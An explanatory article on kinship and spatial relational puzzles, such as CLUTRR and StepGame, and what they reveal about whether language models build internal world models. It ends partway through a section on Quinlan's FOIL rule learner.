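# Kinship and spatial puzzles as a test of whether language models build internal world models

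## What relational puzzles are meant to show about language models

A relational puzzle is a short text that gives a few relations between people or objects, and a question about one it leaves out. Researchers give these puzzles to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write by predicting one word after another. A person who solves one usually has some picture in mind of the family or how the objects are arranged. Researchers disagree about whether a language model that solves one has anything similar. It may represent the people and objects described, or it may have learned from a vast amount of text which answers tend to follow which words.

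Here is one puzzle about a family and one about a table:

> Ana is Ben's mother. Ben is Carl's brother. Carl is Dora's father. Who is Ana to Dora?

> The cup is left of the plate. The plate is above the fork. Where is the cup from the fork?

Ana is Dora's grandmother. Ben and Carl are brothers, so Ben's mother, Ana, is also Carl's mother (the puzzle ignores half-brothers), and Carl is Dora's father. This puzzle has three hops, where a hop is one relation stated in the text. In the table puzzle, which has two hops, the cup is above and to the left of the fork. If the plate is at (0, 0) on a grid, the cup is at (−1, 0) and the fork is at (0, −1), so the cup is one step left and one step up from the fork. This assumes that "left of" means directly left, which is also a convention.

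### From text to answer

A language model splits its input into word pieces, mostly short whole words and fragments of longer ones. It turns each piece into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At every layer, the vector for a piece takes in information from the pieces before it. The vector for "Dora" at the end of the third sentence can therefore contain information about Carl, Ben and Ana, but the vector for "Ana" in the first sentence can't contain any about Dora, who has not appeared yet. Researchers call the vector for one piece at one layer a hidden state. The model uses the final hidden state to compute a probability for every word piece that could come next. The program then picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

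In training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of human-written text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers governing its layers to improve the predictions. No one writes facts about grandmothers into the program. Robert Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, recalls that he, like most people in the field, once expected that someone would have to explain the meanings of words to the machine.

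A model can answer a puzzle immediately or write out its reasoning first. If it has to reply "grandmother" at once, it must combine the three relations in its hidden states, within a fixed number of layers. If it may reason in writing, it can produce the sentence "Ana is Carl's mother" and then use that sentence as further input. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that models were bad at multistep reasoning in their heads but "quite good" when allowed to "think out loud". Written reasoning makes a correct answer more likely but less informative about the hidden states, because part of the record of who is related to whom is in the visible text.

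### What "world model" means here

A world model here means an internal representation of the entities a text describes and the relations between them, which the system uses to answer. For the family puzzle, it would be something in the hidden states that represents four people and the links between them, and that leads to the answer "grandmother". *Language Models as World Models*, a talk at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, similarly describes "world models or situation models" inside language models as structured representations of a situation, from which the model generates its text.

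The phrase "world model" has at least two other common meanings. One is stored knowledge of the real world. A model that places Marseille south of Paris may be recalling a fact that appeared many times in its training data. Ana and the cup exist only in their puzzles, so the model has no stored facts about them and must build any representation of them from the puzzle's text.

The other meaning of "world model" is a simulator. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, defines a world model as a system that takes the state of the world at time *t* and an imagined action and predicts the state at time *t* + 1. Such a system can plan by searching for actions that lead to a desired state. Fei-Fei Li, founder of the startup World Labs, uses the term similarly. In an essay quoted by Fortune (2026), she writes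 that world models learn "the statistical structure of space and time", including how light falls on a surface and how objects respond to force. The cup puzzle doesn't test for this kind of world model. Nothing in the puzzle moves, and a model could solve it without being able to predict what happens to a cup pushed off a table.

Jacob Andreas of MIT proposed a scale of world models that helps show what kind of model the puzzles require. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, explains it with the solar system. The weakest model is a look-up table, a list of memorized answers to fixed questions. A map of the planets provides more information, such as which one is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving parts, also shows their positions at other times. A simulator that includes gravity can show what would happen if the Sun were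 heavier. Solving the two puzzles requires a small map, made anew for each text. Puzzles in which someone then moves the plate require something closer to an orrery.

Mitchell also collects definitions from the literature, one of which is "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representations". A representation is structure-preserving if the relations among its internal parts mirror the relations among the people or objects. To be behaviorally efficacious, it must also affect what the system does, and most of the experimental difficulty lies in this second requirement.

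### Three claims of rising strength

People who report that a language model "has a world model" of a puzzle may be claiming any of the following:

- The model answers correctly.
- A researcher can read the described situation from the model's hidden states.
- The model uses that representation to answer.

Researchers test whether a model can answer correctly by measuring its accuracy on puzzles it has not seen before. To test whether the situation can be read from the model's hidden states, they train a probe, a small predictor that takes those states as input and outputs, say, the position of the cup. To test whether the model uses this information, they intervene on the hidden states during a run, changing them to encode a different situation, and check whether the answer changes to match. For example, if the altered states encode the cup as being to the right of the plate, the model should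 now place it above and to the right of the fork.

Each claim is stronger evidence for a world model than the last, but a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. A model could encode the whole table layout in a readable form and still give the wrong answer because its later layers don't use it. It could also encode the layout this way but reach the correct answer without using it.

Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes a well-known series of experiments on the board game Othello that went through all of these stages. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on 20 million simulated games, each written as a sequence of moves such as "E3, D3, C5", with no information about the board or the rules. The network became nearly perfect at producing legal moves. Neel Nanda and collaborators then showed that very simple probes could read the contents of each square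 from the network's hidden states with 99.5% accuracy. When they altered the states that encoded the board, the predicted moves changed in a consistent way, so the network was using the encoding.

In 2024, a group of student researchers looked at how the network computed the board and found many local rules. One rule, in effect, treats B4 as empty if the move B4 does not occur before A4 in the sequence. Individual rules were sometimes wrong and some contradicted others, but together they nearly always gave the right board. Mitchell likens this to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets well enough by piling up corrections. If the students are right, she adds, what the network has learned does not adapt easily to new situations, such as a game on a 10×10 board. A network can therefore have and use a legible representation that still carries over poorly when the problem changes.

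### The argument from success, premise by premise

Most of the interest in relational puzzles comes from an argument that starts with correct answers alone. Spelled out, it runs:

1. The text does not contain the answer.
2. The model cannot have remembered the answer.
3. No shortcut leads to the answer, a shortcut being a regularity in the wording or the answers that lets a system score well without combining the relations.
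4. So the model must have represented the relations and worked the answer out from them.

Whoever writes the puzzles can check that the answer is missing from the text, but this is only a weak guarantee that a system has to infer it. The word "grandmother" doesn't appear in the family puzzle. The table puzzle, however, contains both "left" and "above", so a system that only collects the direction words will get it right. The same system fails if the question is reversed, because the fork is below and to the right of the cup. Scoring also has to allow for guessing, since a blind guess among eight possible directions is right one time in eight.

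Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, raises the concern that language models rely on memory. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes what they do as "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly what someone stored in it, a language model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word from what it learned in training. Since the training text covers much of the web, it may contain thousands of close variants of a puzzle that looks new to its author. Kambhampati proposes making retrieval less effective and checking whether the model still performs as well. For the family puzzle, this could mean using unusual names, or inventing words for the relations and supplying their meanings.

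Shortcuts are a different worry because a system can use one on an entirely new puzzle. Mitchell's examples come from earlier neural networks. One network learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as malignant partly because malignant lesions in its data more often had a ruler beside them. Another judged whether one sentence implied a second largely by how many words they shared, and its accuracy fell sharply on sentences where word overlap did not help. On the family puzzle, a model might similarly answer "grandmother" whenever "mother" comes early and "father" late. Asking "Who is Ben to Dora?" about the same three sentences would expose this shortcut, because the correct answer is now "uncle". Tests that vary the wording or the question, while holding the required reasoning fixed or changing it in a known way, test the shortcut premise better than any number of further puzzles of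 the original kind.

The conclusion depends on ruling out other explanations, so it is only as good as the list of explanations ruled out. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding of the world*, the MIT economist Ashesh Rambachan also warns that people see models "do impressive things and think they must have understood something about the world". He wants measurements in place of that intuition. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, a 2025 paper, similarly says that the heated debates are about how systems work, and often about whether good performance has any chance of carrying over to inputs unlike those in the test.

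Even if a puzzle rules out memory and shortcuts, one correct answer does not show that the model represented all four people at once. The model must have had the relations mother, brother and father in some form and combined them in the right order, but it could have reduced the chain one pair at a time, keeping only the latest result. The answer is therefore evidence that the model represented the relations along one route through the family. To get evidence about the whole family, researchers must ask many questions about the same text and check whether the answers are consistent, or examine the model's internals.

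### Why families and layouts

Relational puzzles can be about anything with relations in it, but families and spatial layouts have several practical advantages. A dozen or so kinship words, or eight compass-like directions, are enough to build chains of any length, and the rules for combining them fit in a small table. The answers are exact, so a program can mark them.

New instances are also easy to generate. Filling the three places in the cup puzzle from a list of 1,000 objects gives 997,002,000 versions, far more than anyone could have posted online. New names rule out recall of a particular answer, but every version has the same structure, so a model that has learned the pattern "left of, then above" will solve them all. Testing for more than that requires longer chains and new combinations of relations.

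The puzzles use everyday words such as "mother" and "above", which are so common in training data that a model is unlikely to fail because it doesn't know them. But familiar words also bring associations. Plates usually sit on tables and forks beside plates, and a model may rely on these associations even when the puzzle describes an unusual arrangement.

### Who holds what

Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, holds that language models' success at prediction already shows that they understand. To be really good at predicting the next word, he argued in 2023, "you have to understand what's being said. That's the only way." *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities* (Buntz, 2024) reports how he described the process at a conference in August 2024. He said that the model converts words into features, the features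 interact, and the result predicts the features of the next word. For Hinton "that is understanding". He still held this view in June 2026, when he discussed with Big Technology, a technology newsletter and podcast, why he believes that today's systems already understand people. A shorter version of his argument, quoted by CEOInterviews, a site that collects public remarks, is that "you can't answer a question unless you understand the question", which omits the premises about memory and shortcuts from the argument from success.

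Sutskever's version has more structure. In March 2023 he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, that text is "a projection of the world", and that a network that compresses text well enough must learn something about the process that produced it. His example, in the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), is a detective novel that breaks off just before the culprit's name on the last page. He suggests that predicting the name well requires understanding the plot. This is a book-length relational puzzle, and it is open to the same doubt, because a reader who has noticed that the obvious suspect is seldom guilty will beat chance without following any clues. In November 2025 Sutskever himself stressed to Patel that models generalize much worse than people do.

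The statistician Andrew Gelman objected to Hinton's claim that training a system to predict the next word really well forces it to understand. In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023), he writes that much of what he says in research meetings is associative, one thing reminding him of another, and is often useful. Careful reasoning feels different to him and takes deliberate effort. If people can produce good continuations by association, good continuations do not prove reasoning. His colleague Bob Carpenter replied below the post that a system has to track who did what to whom before it can use pronouns sensibly, and that people tend to call whatever does this tracking a model of the world. The family puzzle tests for a world model in a sense close to Carpenter's minimal one. Gelman relies on introspection, which can show that people do a lot by association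 but cannot show how much a language model does that way.

LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued in *AI and the limits of language* (August 2022) that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence, because most human knowledge is not linguistic. They grant that a question usually has few right answers and endless wrong ones, and that learning to predict the right ones forces a system to acquire real skills, such as "figuring out a logic puzzle", but they call the resulting understanding shallow. They also write that language excels at expressing discrete objects and the relationships between them, but struggles with irregular shapes and motion. Kinship chains and grid layouts consist of relationships between discrete objects, so they are among the things the essay says language expresses well.

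LeCun has since made the point about action more forcefully. In a lecture on April 1, 2026, he described language models as "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and said that almost no current agents can predict the outcomes of their own actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). *From Tokens to States* (2026) replies directly to his view that language models predict words and not states of the world. The reply is that this view confuses the interface with the representation, since words are the input and output, while the world model, if there is one, is in the hidden states. The Othello results support this reply, because that network received only moves and came to encode a board, but neither those results nor a perfect score on the cup puzzle bears on LeCun's larger claim about physical prediction.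 One of his complaints does apply to relational puzzles. In the conversation with Manyika, he says that a system that seemed smart can suddenly fail on a basic notion because no one trained it for that version of the question. Kambhampati's account leads to the same expectation, which can be tested by rewording a puzzle.

In a 2022 survey cited by Mitchell, researchers in language processing were almost evenly split on whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Mitchell herself concluded in February 2025 that strong evidence for abstract world models in language models was still missing. Networks trained on a single narrow domain, such as Othello, chess or mazes, had provided some evidence, but there were signs that even these relied on large collections of heuristics. Quanta Magazine gave a similar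 picture in September 2025, comparing researchers to the blind men who look for an elephant and find a piece of snake, a chunk of tree and some rope. Mitchell suspects that people form abstract models partly because they have too little working memory to store enormous numbers of specific rules, which a large network can do. If she is right, a language model could solve a great many family puzzles before its lack of an internal family tree became apparent.

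## How kinship and spatial puzzles are built, and the shortcuts they leave open

Most relational puzzles come from a generator, a program that makes up a family or a layout, works out the relations in it, and writes down only some of them. One of the relations it leaves out becomes the question. The way the generator does this determines which shortcuts a system can take.

The forerunner of the current puzzles is bAbI, a set of 20 small question-answering tasks. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015) likens them to the tests that programmers write for software. Each question comes with a short text and usually has a one-word answer, and anyone who can read the text can in principle answer every question correctly. Two of the tasks are spatial, one about relative position and one about finding a path. Neural networks soon solved both almost perfectly, which Shi, Zhang and Lipani (2022),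 in *StepGame*, attributed to the data. The same four named entities appeared in every text, there were only four directions, one or two sentences were enough to answer, and many test items were also in the training set. When they trained the same kinds of network on their own harder dataset, one network averaged 29.2% on chains of one to five links, compared with 98.9% on the two bAbI tasks. The new test stories also contained distracting facts that the new training stories lacked, so the drop has several causes.

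### From a family tree to a story

Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), in *CLUTRR*, built the generator of kinship puzzles that researchers still use in 2026. It works in six steps:

1. It draws a random family, with genders, marriages and children. At the default settings, which Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) kept in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, a family has three generations and at most four siblings.
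2. It applies a fixed list of kinship rules again and again, until the tree also records grandparents, aunts, nephews and so on.
3. It picks two people. The relation between them is the answer.
4. It replaces that relation with a chain of others that imply it.
5. It can add distracting facts.
6. It turns the facts into sentences.

The fourth step runs the reasoning backwards. The program can start from "Ana is Dora's grandmother", look up a rule that yields a grandmother, and replace the fact with "Carl is Dora's father" and "Ana is Carl's mother". It can then replace "Ana is Carl's mother" with "Ben is Carl's brother" and "Ana is Ben's mother", which gives the three-hop puzzle about Ana and Dora. Each further replacement adds a hop.

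For the sentences, Sinha and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write 6,016 little stories, each based on one, two or three facts. The program joins these stories to make longer chains and fills in names from a list of 300. In one example, Frank goes to the park with his father Brett and phones his brother Boyd, who takes his son Jim to a baseball game. The system is given two names, Brett and Jim, and has to choose the relation between them from 22 options. Curth and colleagues use a plainer version, with one short sentence per link and no distracting facts. Their text ends in the middle of a sentence, such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", so the next word is the answer.

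Distracting facts come in three kinds. An irrelevant fact branches off the chain but doesn't help reach the answer. A disconnected fact concerns people who have no link to the chain. A supporting fact adds a second, longer route between people on the chain, so it is consistent with the answer but not needed to find it. Without any of these, a system can treat every sentence as necessary to the answer.

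### Kinship composes by table

A composition table gives, for each pair of relations, the relation or relations that follow when they are chained. CLUTRR's has 16 entries. Eleven of them combine the four basic relations, where the row comes first, so that the top left cell is "a parent's parent":

| | parent | child | sibling | spouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **parent's** | grandparent | sibling | uncle or aunt | no rule |
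| **child's** | no rule | grandchild | child | son- or daughter-in-law |
| **sibling's** | parent | niece or nephew | sibling | no rule |
| **spouse's** | parent-in-law | child | no rule | no rule |

The other five rules cover longer links. A spouse's grandchild and a grandchild's sibling are grandchildren, a sibling's grandparent is a grandparent, a child's grandparent is a parent, and a child's uncle or aunt is a sibling. The rules leave out gender, and the program adds it back at the end based on the person the question is about.

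To answer "Who is Ana to Dora?", we trace the path from Dora to Ana. Dora's father is Carl, Carl's brother is Ben, and Ben's mother is Ana, so the chain is father, brother, mother. A brother's mother is also one's own mother, so the chain shortens to father, mother. A father's mother is a grandmother, so Ana is Dora's grandmother.

Working from the other end fails because a father's brother is an uncle, but the table has no entry for an uncle's mother. A solver therefore has to try different groupings. *Less but Sufficient* (Jwa, Oh and colleagues, 2026) does this by treating the rules as a grammar and running a standard parsing algorithm on the chain, as if it were a sentence. A system that collects the relation words without their order cannot distinguish a brother's mother, who is one's mother, from a mother's brother, who is one's uncle.

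### Positions compose by addition

StepGame, the spatial counterpart, draws *k* + 1 entities from a pool of 26 and links them in a chain with *k* relations. Each relation is one of eight directions, four straight and four diagonal. The generator writes one sentence per link from templates that crowdworkers supplied, shuffles the sentences, and asks about two entities picked at random from the chain. The answer is one of the eight directions or "overlap". As the paper describes the procedure, the two entities need not be the ends of the chain. If every pair is equally likely, a question about a ten-link story takes only four hops on average.

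Each direction is a step on a grid. Right is (1, 0), above is (0, 1), above-left is (−1, 1), and so on. To find where A is from B, add up the steps along the path from B to A, and keep only the sign of each coordinate:

answer = (sign of Σ*x*, sign of Σ*y*)

In the table puzzle, the path from the fork to the cup goes one step up to the plate and then one step left: (0, 1) + (−1, 0) = (−1, 1). The negative first coordinate means left and the positive second coordinate means above, so the cup is above and to the left of the fork. Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) wrote this rule as a few lines of a logic program in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*. The rule uses only the signs, so an object at (−3, 0) is "left" and one at (−3, 1) is "above-left", although it's mostly to the left.

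The spatial puzzle is in one respect easier than the family one, because adding its steps in any order gives the same total. A system can count the steps without combining relations pair by pair. It still has to work out the direction of each step from the wording, because "A is left of B" and "B is right of A" describe the same step.

The grid also fixes positions that ordinary English leaves open. If A is left of B and B is right of C, A could be on either side of C in a real room, because the distances aren't given. In StepGame every step is the same length, so A and C end up in the same place. *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (2024) criticizes the benchmark because every relation has a fixed angle and distance, which gives every story a unique solution and keeps the reasoning simple. A wrong answer in such a case may only mean that the system didn't treat the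 steps as equal.

### When two relations leave several possible

Researchers in qualitative spatial reasoning deliberately use vaguer relations. The best-known system, RCC-8 (the region connection calculus), has eight relations between regions. Two regions can be disconnected, touch from outside, partly overlap or coincide. One can also lie inside the other, either touching its boundary or not, and each of these has an inverse. Exactly one of the eight relations holds between any two regions.

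Composing two relations often leaves more than one possible result. If a pond touches a lawn from outside, and the lawn lies well inside a park, then the pond must either extend partly outside the park, lie inside it and touch its edge, or lie well inside it. If *x* is disconnected from *y* and *y* from *z*, all eight relations between *x* and *z* remain possible. *An Evaluation of ChatGPT-4's Qualitative Spatial Reasoning Capabilities in RCC-8* (2023) found that the chatbot reasoned incorrectly about this last case.

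Scoring has to change accordingly. In *Can Large Language Models Reason about the Region Connection Calculus?*, Cohn and Blackwell (2024) asked six models for every possible relation in each of 49 compositions, 30 times each. They scored each reply by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of relations in both the reply and the correct set by the number in either. A model that mentions only partial overlap for the pond scores 1/3, and guessing scores about 0.31. The best of the six, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave exactly the right set in 34.9% of its replies.

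People rarely list all the possibilities either. Cohn and Blackwell recount a 2007 experiment in which 20 German and 20 Mongolian speakers named one relation for each ambiguous composition. Depending on the composition, between 30% and 87.5% chose the most popular relation, compared with 12.5% expected by chance, and both groups chose "disconnected" whenever it was possible. The usual explanation is that people build only the simplest arrangement that fits the text. A system could therefore have a good model of one layout and still do badly on a test that asks for all possible layouts.

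### Families with more than one reading

Kinship tables look exact because their makers have already decided the ambiguous cases. Sinha and colleagues say they chose their rules to avoid ambiguity, but their instructions to crowdworkers include an ambiguous case. Vincent is Tim's son and Martha is Tim's wife, and the instructions give as an "implied fact" that Martha is Vincent's mother, although she may be his stepmother.

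Jwa and colleagues counted how often this matters in 4,361 CLUTRR test questions. About 47% of them use at least one of four compositions that allow a step-relation or an in-law. Matched against CLUTRR's rules, the four are:

- a spouse's child, who may be a stepchild;
- a spouse's grandchild, likewise;
- a child's grandparent, who may be one's parent-in-law;
- a child's uncle or aunt, who may be one's spouse's sibling.

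That leaves 2,307 questions. Only 330 of these remain valid if half-siblings are possible, and all 330 are two-hop puzzles. The Ana and Dora puzzle has no step or in-law readings, but it fails the stricter half-sibling test because it ignores half-brothers. The table also cannot reduce the shortest path in 158 of the questions, although most of those have a longer path that works.

A chain of relations is also ambiguous when it may lead back to the person it started from. *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (2023) shows a model working through the chain from Christine to Nicole, which runs mother, son, sister, grandmother. The model takes a mother's son to be a brother, which could be wrong for a man, because his mother's son may be himself. Christine is presumably a woman, so that step is fine, but the next step treats her brother's sister as her sister, and that sister could be Christine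 herself. The answer is the same either way, because Christine and her sister would have the same grandmother. Puzzles that name everyone usually avoid the problem by the convention that different names mean different people.

A scorer that accepts only one label marks "stepson" and "it depends" as wrong, even where they are the better answers. A result from Jwa and colleagues suggests how much this can lower scores. They gave GPT-5, with reasoning switched on, 264 CLUTRR questions and a prompt that let it reply that the facts were insufficient or contradictory. Its answers matched the label 44.7% of the time, and 89.0% when the prompt also included CLUTRR's rules. The rules may also have helped the model compose relations, so the gain may not come entirely from settling doubtful cases, but a gap that large makes it hard to treat a raw CLUTRR score as a measure of reasoning.

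People seem to adopt the convention without much trouble. In Sinha and colleagues' trial, trained annotators with unlimited time matched every label, but crowdworkers with a time limit matched only 85% at two hops and 41% at six.

Keeping only the unambiguous questions is only a partial fix, because it also removes the long chains. A designer who wants long chains with unambiguous answers can state the missing facts, for example that all siblings share both parents and nobody has remarried, or put the rules in the prompt.

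### Labels that are simply wrong

StepGame has a different problem. Its labels come from the relations used to generate the sentences, but some sentence templates misstate those relations. Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, checked all 214 templates and found 14 wrong. Several put the first object to the left of the second when it should be to the right. Four cannot be repaired in the existing data because two leave out one of the objects and two are used for several directions, which makes the intended one unclear.

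Fourteen bad templates affect a surprising share of the test, because a long story draws on many:

| Links in the story | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected, no distracting facts | 7.64% | 32.54% | 54.29% |
| Affected, with distracting facts | 20.43% | 57.13% | 74.21% |

The first row is what we would expect by chance. If each sentence has a 7.64% risk of being faulty, the probability that ten sentences contain at least one fault is 1 − 0.9236¹⁰ = 55%.

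A faulty sentence doesn't always make the label wrong. It may not be on the path between the two objects in the question, or it may change the sum but not its sign. Yang and colleagues compared the labels of 1,000 stories with distracting facts to the output of their logic program and found 107 wrong labels, far fewer than the number of stories with a faulty sentence. In one of the mislabeled stories, J is to the right of Y, but the label says that Y is to the right of J.

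Yang and colleagues found 16 data mistakes in 400 stories from a repaired version of CLUTRR, including one in which Bruno is labeled as Maryann's uncle but is her son in the text. They also found two malformed questions in bAbI. Errors like these limit how high a system that reasons correctly can score. A network trained on the same data can exceed that limit by learning the mistakes, and Yang and colleagues suspect that one of StepGame's top scorers did.

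### The shortcuts, and designs that remove them

A puzzle with correct labels can still have shortcuts. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained models on the bAbI texts without the questions, and the models still got more than half the answers right on 14 of the 20 tasks. Asking several different questions about the same text removes that shortcut, because a system that ignores the question must give the same answer to all of them.

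In kinship puzzles, the gender implied by a name can rule out half the possible answers. CLUTRR's 22 labels are 11 relations with a male and a female form each, so a system that reads "Dora" as a woman's name can eliminate 11 labels before combining any relations. Invented names or neutral placeholders remove this cue, and Sinha and colleagues used placeholders in their experiments. But some puzzles can't be solved without knowing the gender. The answer to "Who is Dora to Ana?" may be "granddaughter" when only the name shows that Dora is female. With placeholders, several of their networks did better when distracting facts were added, one rising from 58% to 76%. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the extra sentences gave clues about gender. It's better to ask for "grandchild" or to state everyone's gender.

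Models can also exploit uneven answer frequencies. A generator that picks each direction with equal probability doesn't produce each answer equally often, because the steps in a long chain seldom cancel exactly along either axis. After ten random steps on StepGame's grid, each diagonal answer has a probability of about 18%, each straight one about 6%, and "overlap" about 2%. Always answering "above-left" would then score about 18%, compared with 11% for random guessing. Researchers can prevent this by balancing the answers at every chain length, either by discarding surplus puzzles or by choosing the answer first and building a chain to fit. Otherwise, they should report the score from always giving the most common answer.

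A system can also use the last relation on the path as a clue. In "father, brother, mother", the last word shows that the answer is female. In five of CLUTRR's 16 rules, the result is the same as the second of the two relations, as when a sister's grandmother is a grandmother, and in two others it is the same as the first. Copying a word from the story therefore works fairly well on short puzzles. Sinha and colleagues hold out 10% of the possible chains of three or more relations, so training covers every rule but not every combination. This penalizes memorizing combinations, though copying would still work on some of the new ones. A stricter design uses only chains whose answer differs from every relation in the text.

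When the facts come in path order, a system can read from left to right and update one running result, as in the stories that Curth and colleagues use. Shuffling the sentences, as StepGame does, means it also has to work out which facts connect. Jwa and colleagues shuffled the facts in CLUTRR puzzles that had no distracting facts, and the accuracy of seven recent open models fell by 5 to 25 percentage points, even though the facts and the answers stayed the same. A model that first built a complete family tree and then consulted it should do equally well in any order, so the drop is evidence that these models don't work that way, at least when they answer directly.

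The last shortcut is memory. Shi and colleagues found that 23.2% of the test items in bAbI's position task also appeared in its training set, and 80.2% in the path-finding task, counting only the sentences needed for the answer. Their own remedy is sheer number. Before any variation in wording, the number of possible StepGame stories with *k* links is

(*k* + 1)! · C(26, *k* + 1) · 16^*k* · (*k*!/2) · 2 · C(*k* + 1, 2)

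where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* things from *n*. The factors count the orders and choices of entities, the relations and the two ways to state each, the orders of the sentences, and the questions. One link gives 10,400 stories and two give almost 24 million. The overlap between training and test fell to 1.09%, all of it from one-link stories.

But a new story can still repeat a combination of directions from training. Two links allow only 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of directions, and the training set has 10,000 two-link stories, or about 156 for each pair. A network could memorize all 64 results without learning to add directions. Ten links allow more than a billion sequences, so unseen chain lengths are a more demanding test. Sinha and colleagues trained networks on chains of up to three or four relations and tested them on chains of up to ten. *Enhancing Small Language Models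 Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding* (Kelesis, Bougiatiotis and Paliouras, 2026) uses the same split for a network that passes hints to a language model.

Wording can leak in the same way. Sinha and colleagues normally reserved a fifth of the crowdworkers' stories for testing. When they used the same, smaller set of stories in both training and testing, the networks that read text caught up with one that received the family tree directly. Much of the earlier gap was evidently due to unfamiliar sentences.

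All these splits assume that the researcher controls the training data. Nobody can say which chain lengths a language model's training data contained, and it may include CLUTRR and StepGame, since both are public. Even a freshly generated three-hop family puzzle may resemble puzzles the model was trained on, so it isn't new in the way it would be for a network trained only on two-hop puzzles.

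## A neural network and a rule learner on the same family trees

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a small neural network on a single page's worth of facts about two invented families. Ross Quinlan, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, later gave the same facts to a program that learns explicit rules. Both programs correctly answered most of the questions held back from training. But the network could not answer questions about anyone outside the two families, and some of the rules that Quinlan's program learned fit these families perfectly but would fail in others.

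### A hundred facts about 24 people

One family is English and the other Italian. Each has 12 people in three generations, and the two trees have the same shape. In the English tree, Christopher and Penelope are the parents of Arthur and Victoria, and Andrew and Christine are the parents of James and Jennifer. Victoria and James have two children, Colin and Charlotte. Arthur is married to Margaret, and Jennifer to Charles. Each person in the English tree has a counterpart in the Italian tree, and Colin's is Alfonso.

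A question consists of a person and a relation, such as "Colin, aunt". The 12 relations are father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. With 24 people, that makes 288 possible questions, but only 104 have an answer. Christopher's father, for example, isn't in the tree. Eight of the 104 have two correct answers. Colin's aunts are Margaret and Jennifer, and the network has to pick out both. Hinton trained the network on 100 of these facts and tested it on the other four.

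In a relational puzzle, the text states the facts. Here the question comes without any text, so the network has to store both families in the strengths of its connections. It has five layers:

1. The input layer has 24 units for people and 12 for relations. For "Colin, aunt", only the Colin unit and the aunt unit are on.
2. The person units feed a group of six units, and the relation units feed another six. Six numbers between 0 and 1 therefore have to represent the person.
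3. Twelve central units combine the two groups.
4. Six more units have to describe the answer.
5. The output layer has 24 units, one for each person.

Each unit multiplies the output of every unit that feeds it by the strength, or weight, of the connection, and adds up the results. It turns the total *x* into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). The weights start out small and random. The training method, backpropagation, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the total squared error, then adjusts all the weights to reduce that error. After 1,500 passes through the 100 facts, every correct output unit was above 0.8 and every other one was below 0.2.

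### What the six person units learned

The input does not show which people are similar, because Colin's unit is no more like his sister's than like an Italian grandmother's. When Hinton inspected the weights leading to the six person units, he found that one unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate level of activity for the middle one, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of these features appears in the training facts, but they are useful because the relations depend on them in regular ways. For example, a person's relatives all have the same nationality, and a father is always one generation above his child.

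None of the six units representing the first person encoded sex, probably because each of the 12 relation words already determines the sex of the answer, so the first person's sex adds nothing. One of the six relation units served only to predict the sex of the answer. A network can therefore answer all its training questions correctly even if its representation of Colin doesn't include that he is male.

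Hinton called the steps from question to answer micro-inferences. Each one uses a few features of the person and the relation to infer a feature of the answer. In his example, if the first person is old and the relation requires two people of the same age, as "husband" does in these conventional families, then the answer is old too. For "Colin, aunt", one micro-inference could supply "English", another "middle generation" and a third "female". That leaves Margaret, Jennifer and Victoria, so the network needs something more to exclude Victoria, who is Colin's mother. Each micro-inference applies to many facts, which makes this method more compact than storing the facts one by one. Hinton compared micro-inferences to scientific laws, but conceded that scientists would not normally be satisfied with a theory made of a very large number of statistical "laws". The same objection applies to the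 local rules that students later found in the Othello network.

The matching shape of the trees helped because most of the six units representing people did not encode nationality. Colin and Alfonso therefore had similar representations, and training on the aunts of one also improved the answer for the other. This overlap shows in the test outputs, where the network slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other family for all four held-out questions.

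This kind of sharing has limits. *A comparison of learning transfer in networks and humans* (Phillips, 1998) describes a series of puzzles with the same structure but new symbols each time. By the fourth puzzle, people correctly predicted six of the eight responses, the most anyone could do without guessing. A small network that reused its middle layers learned one puzzle but transferred nothing to the next. Hinton's network trained on both families at once and saw nearly all the facts about each. Its success shows that the overlap between the families can fill a few gaps, which is much easier than learning a third family from a handful of facts.

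### A rule built one condition at a time

Quinlan (1990) introduced the program FOIL in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*. It began as an attempt to adapt simpler rule-learning methods to Hinton's task. FOIL learns one relation at a time, using the facts about the other relations as background. Its rules have the form "A is B's mother if...", followed by conditions, where A and B can stand for anyone.

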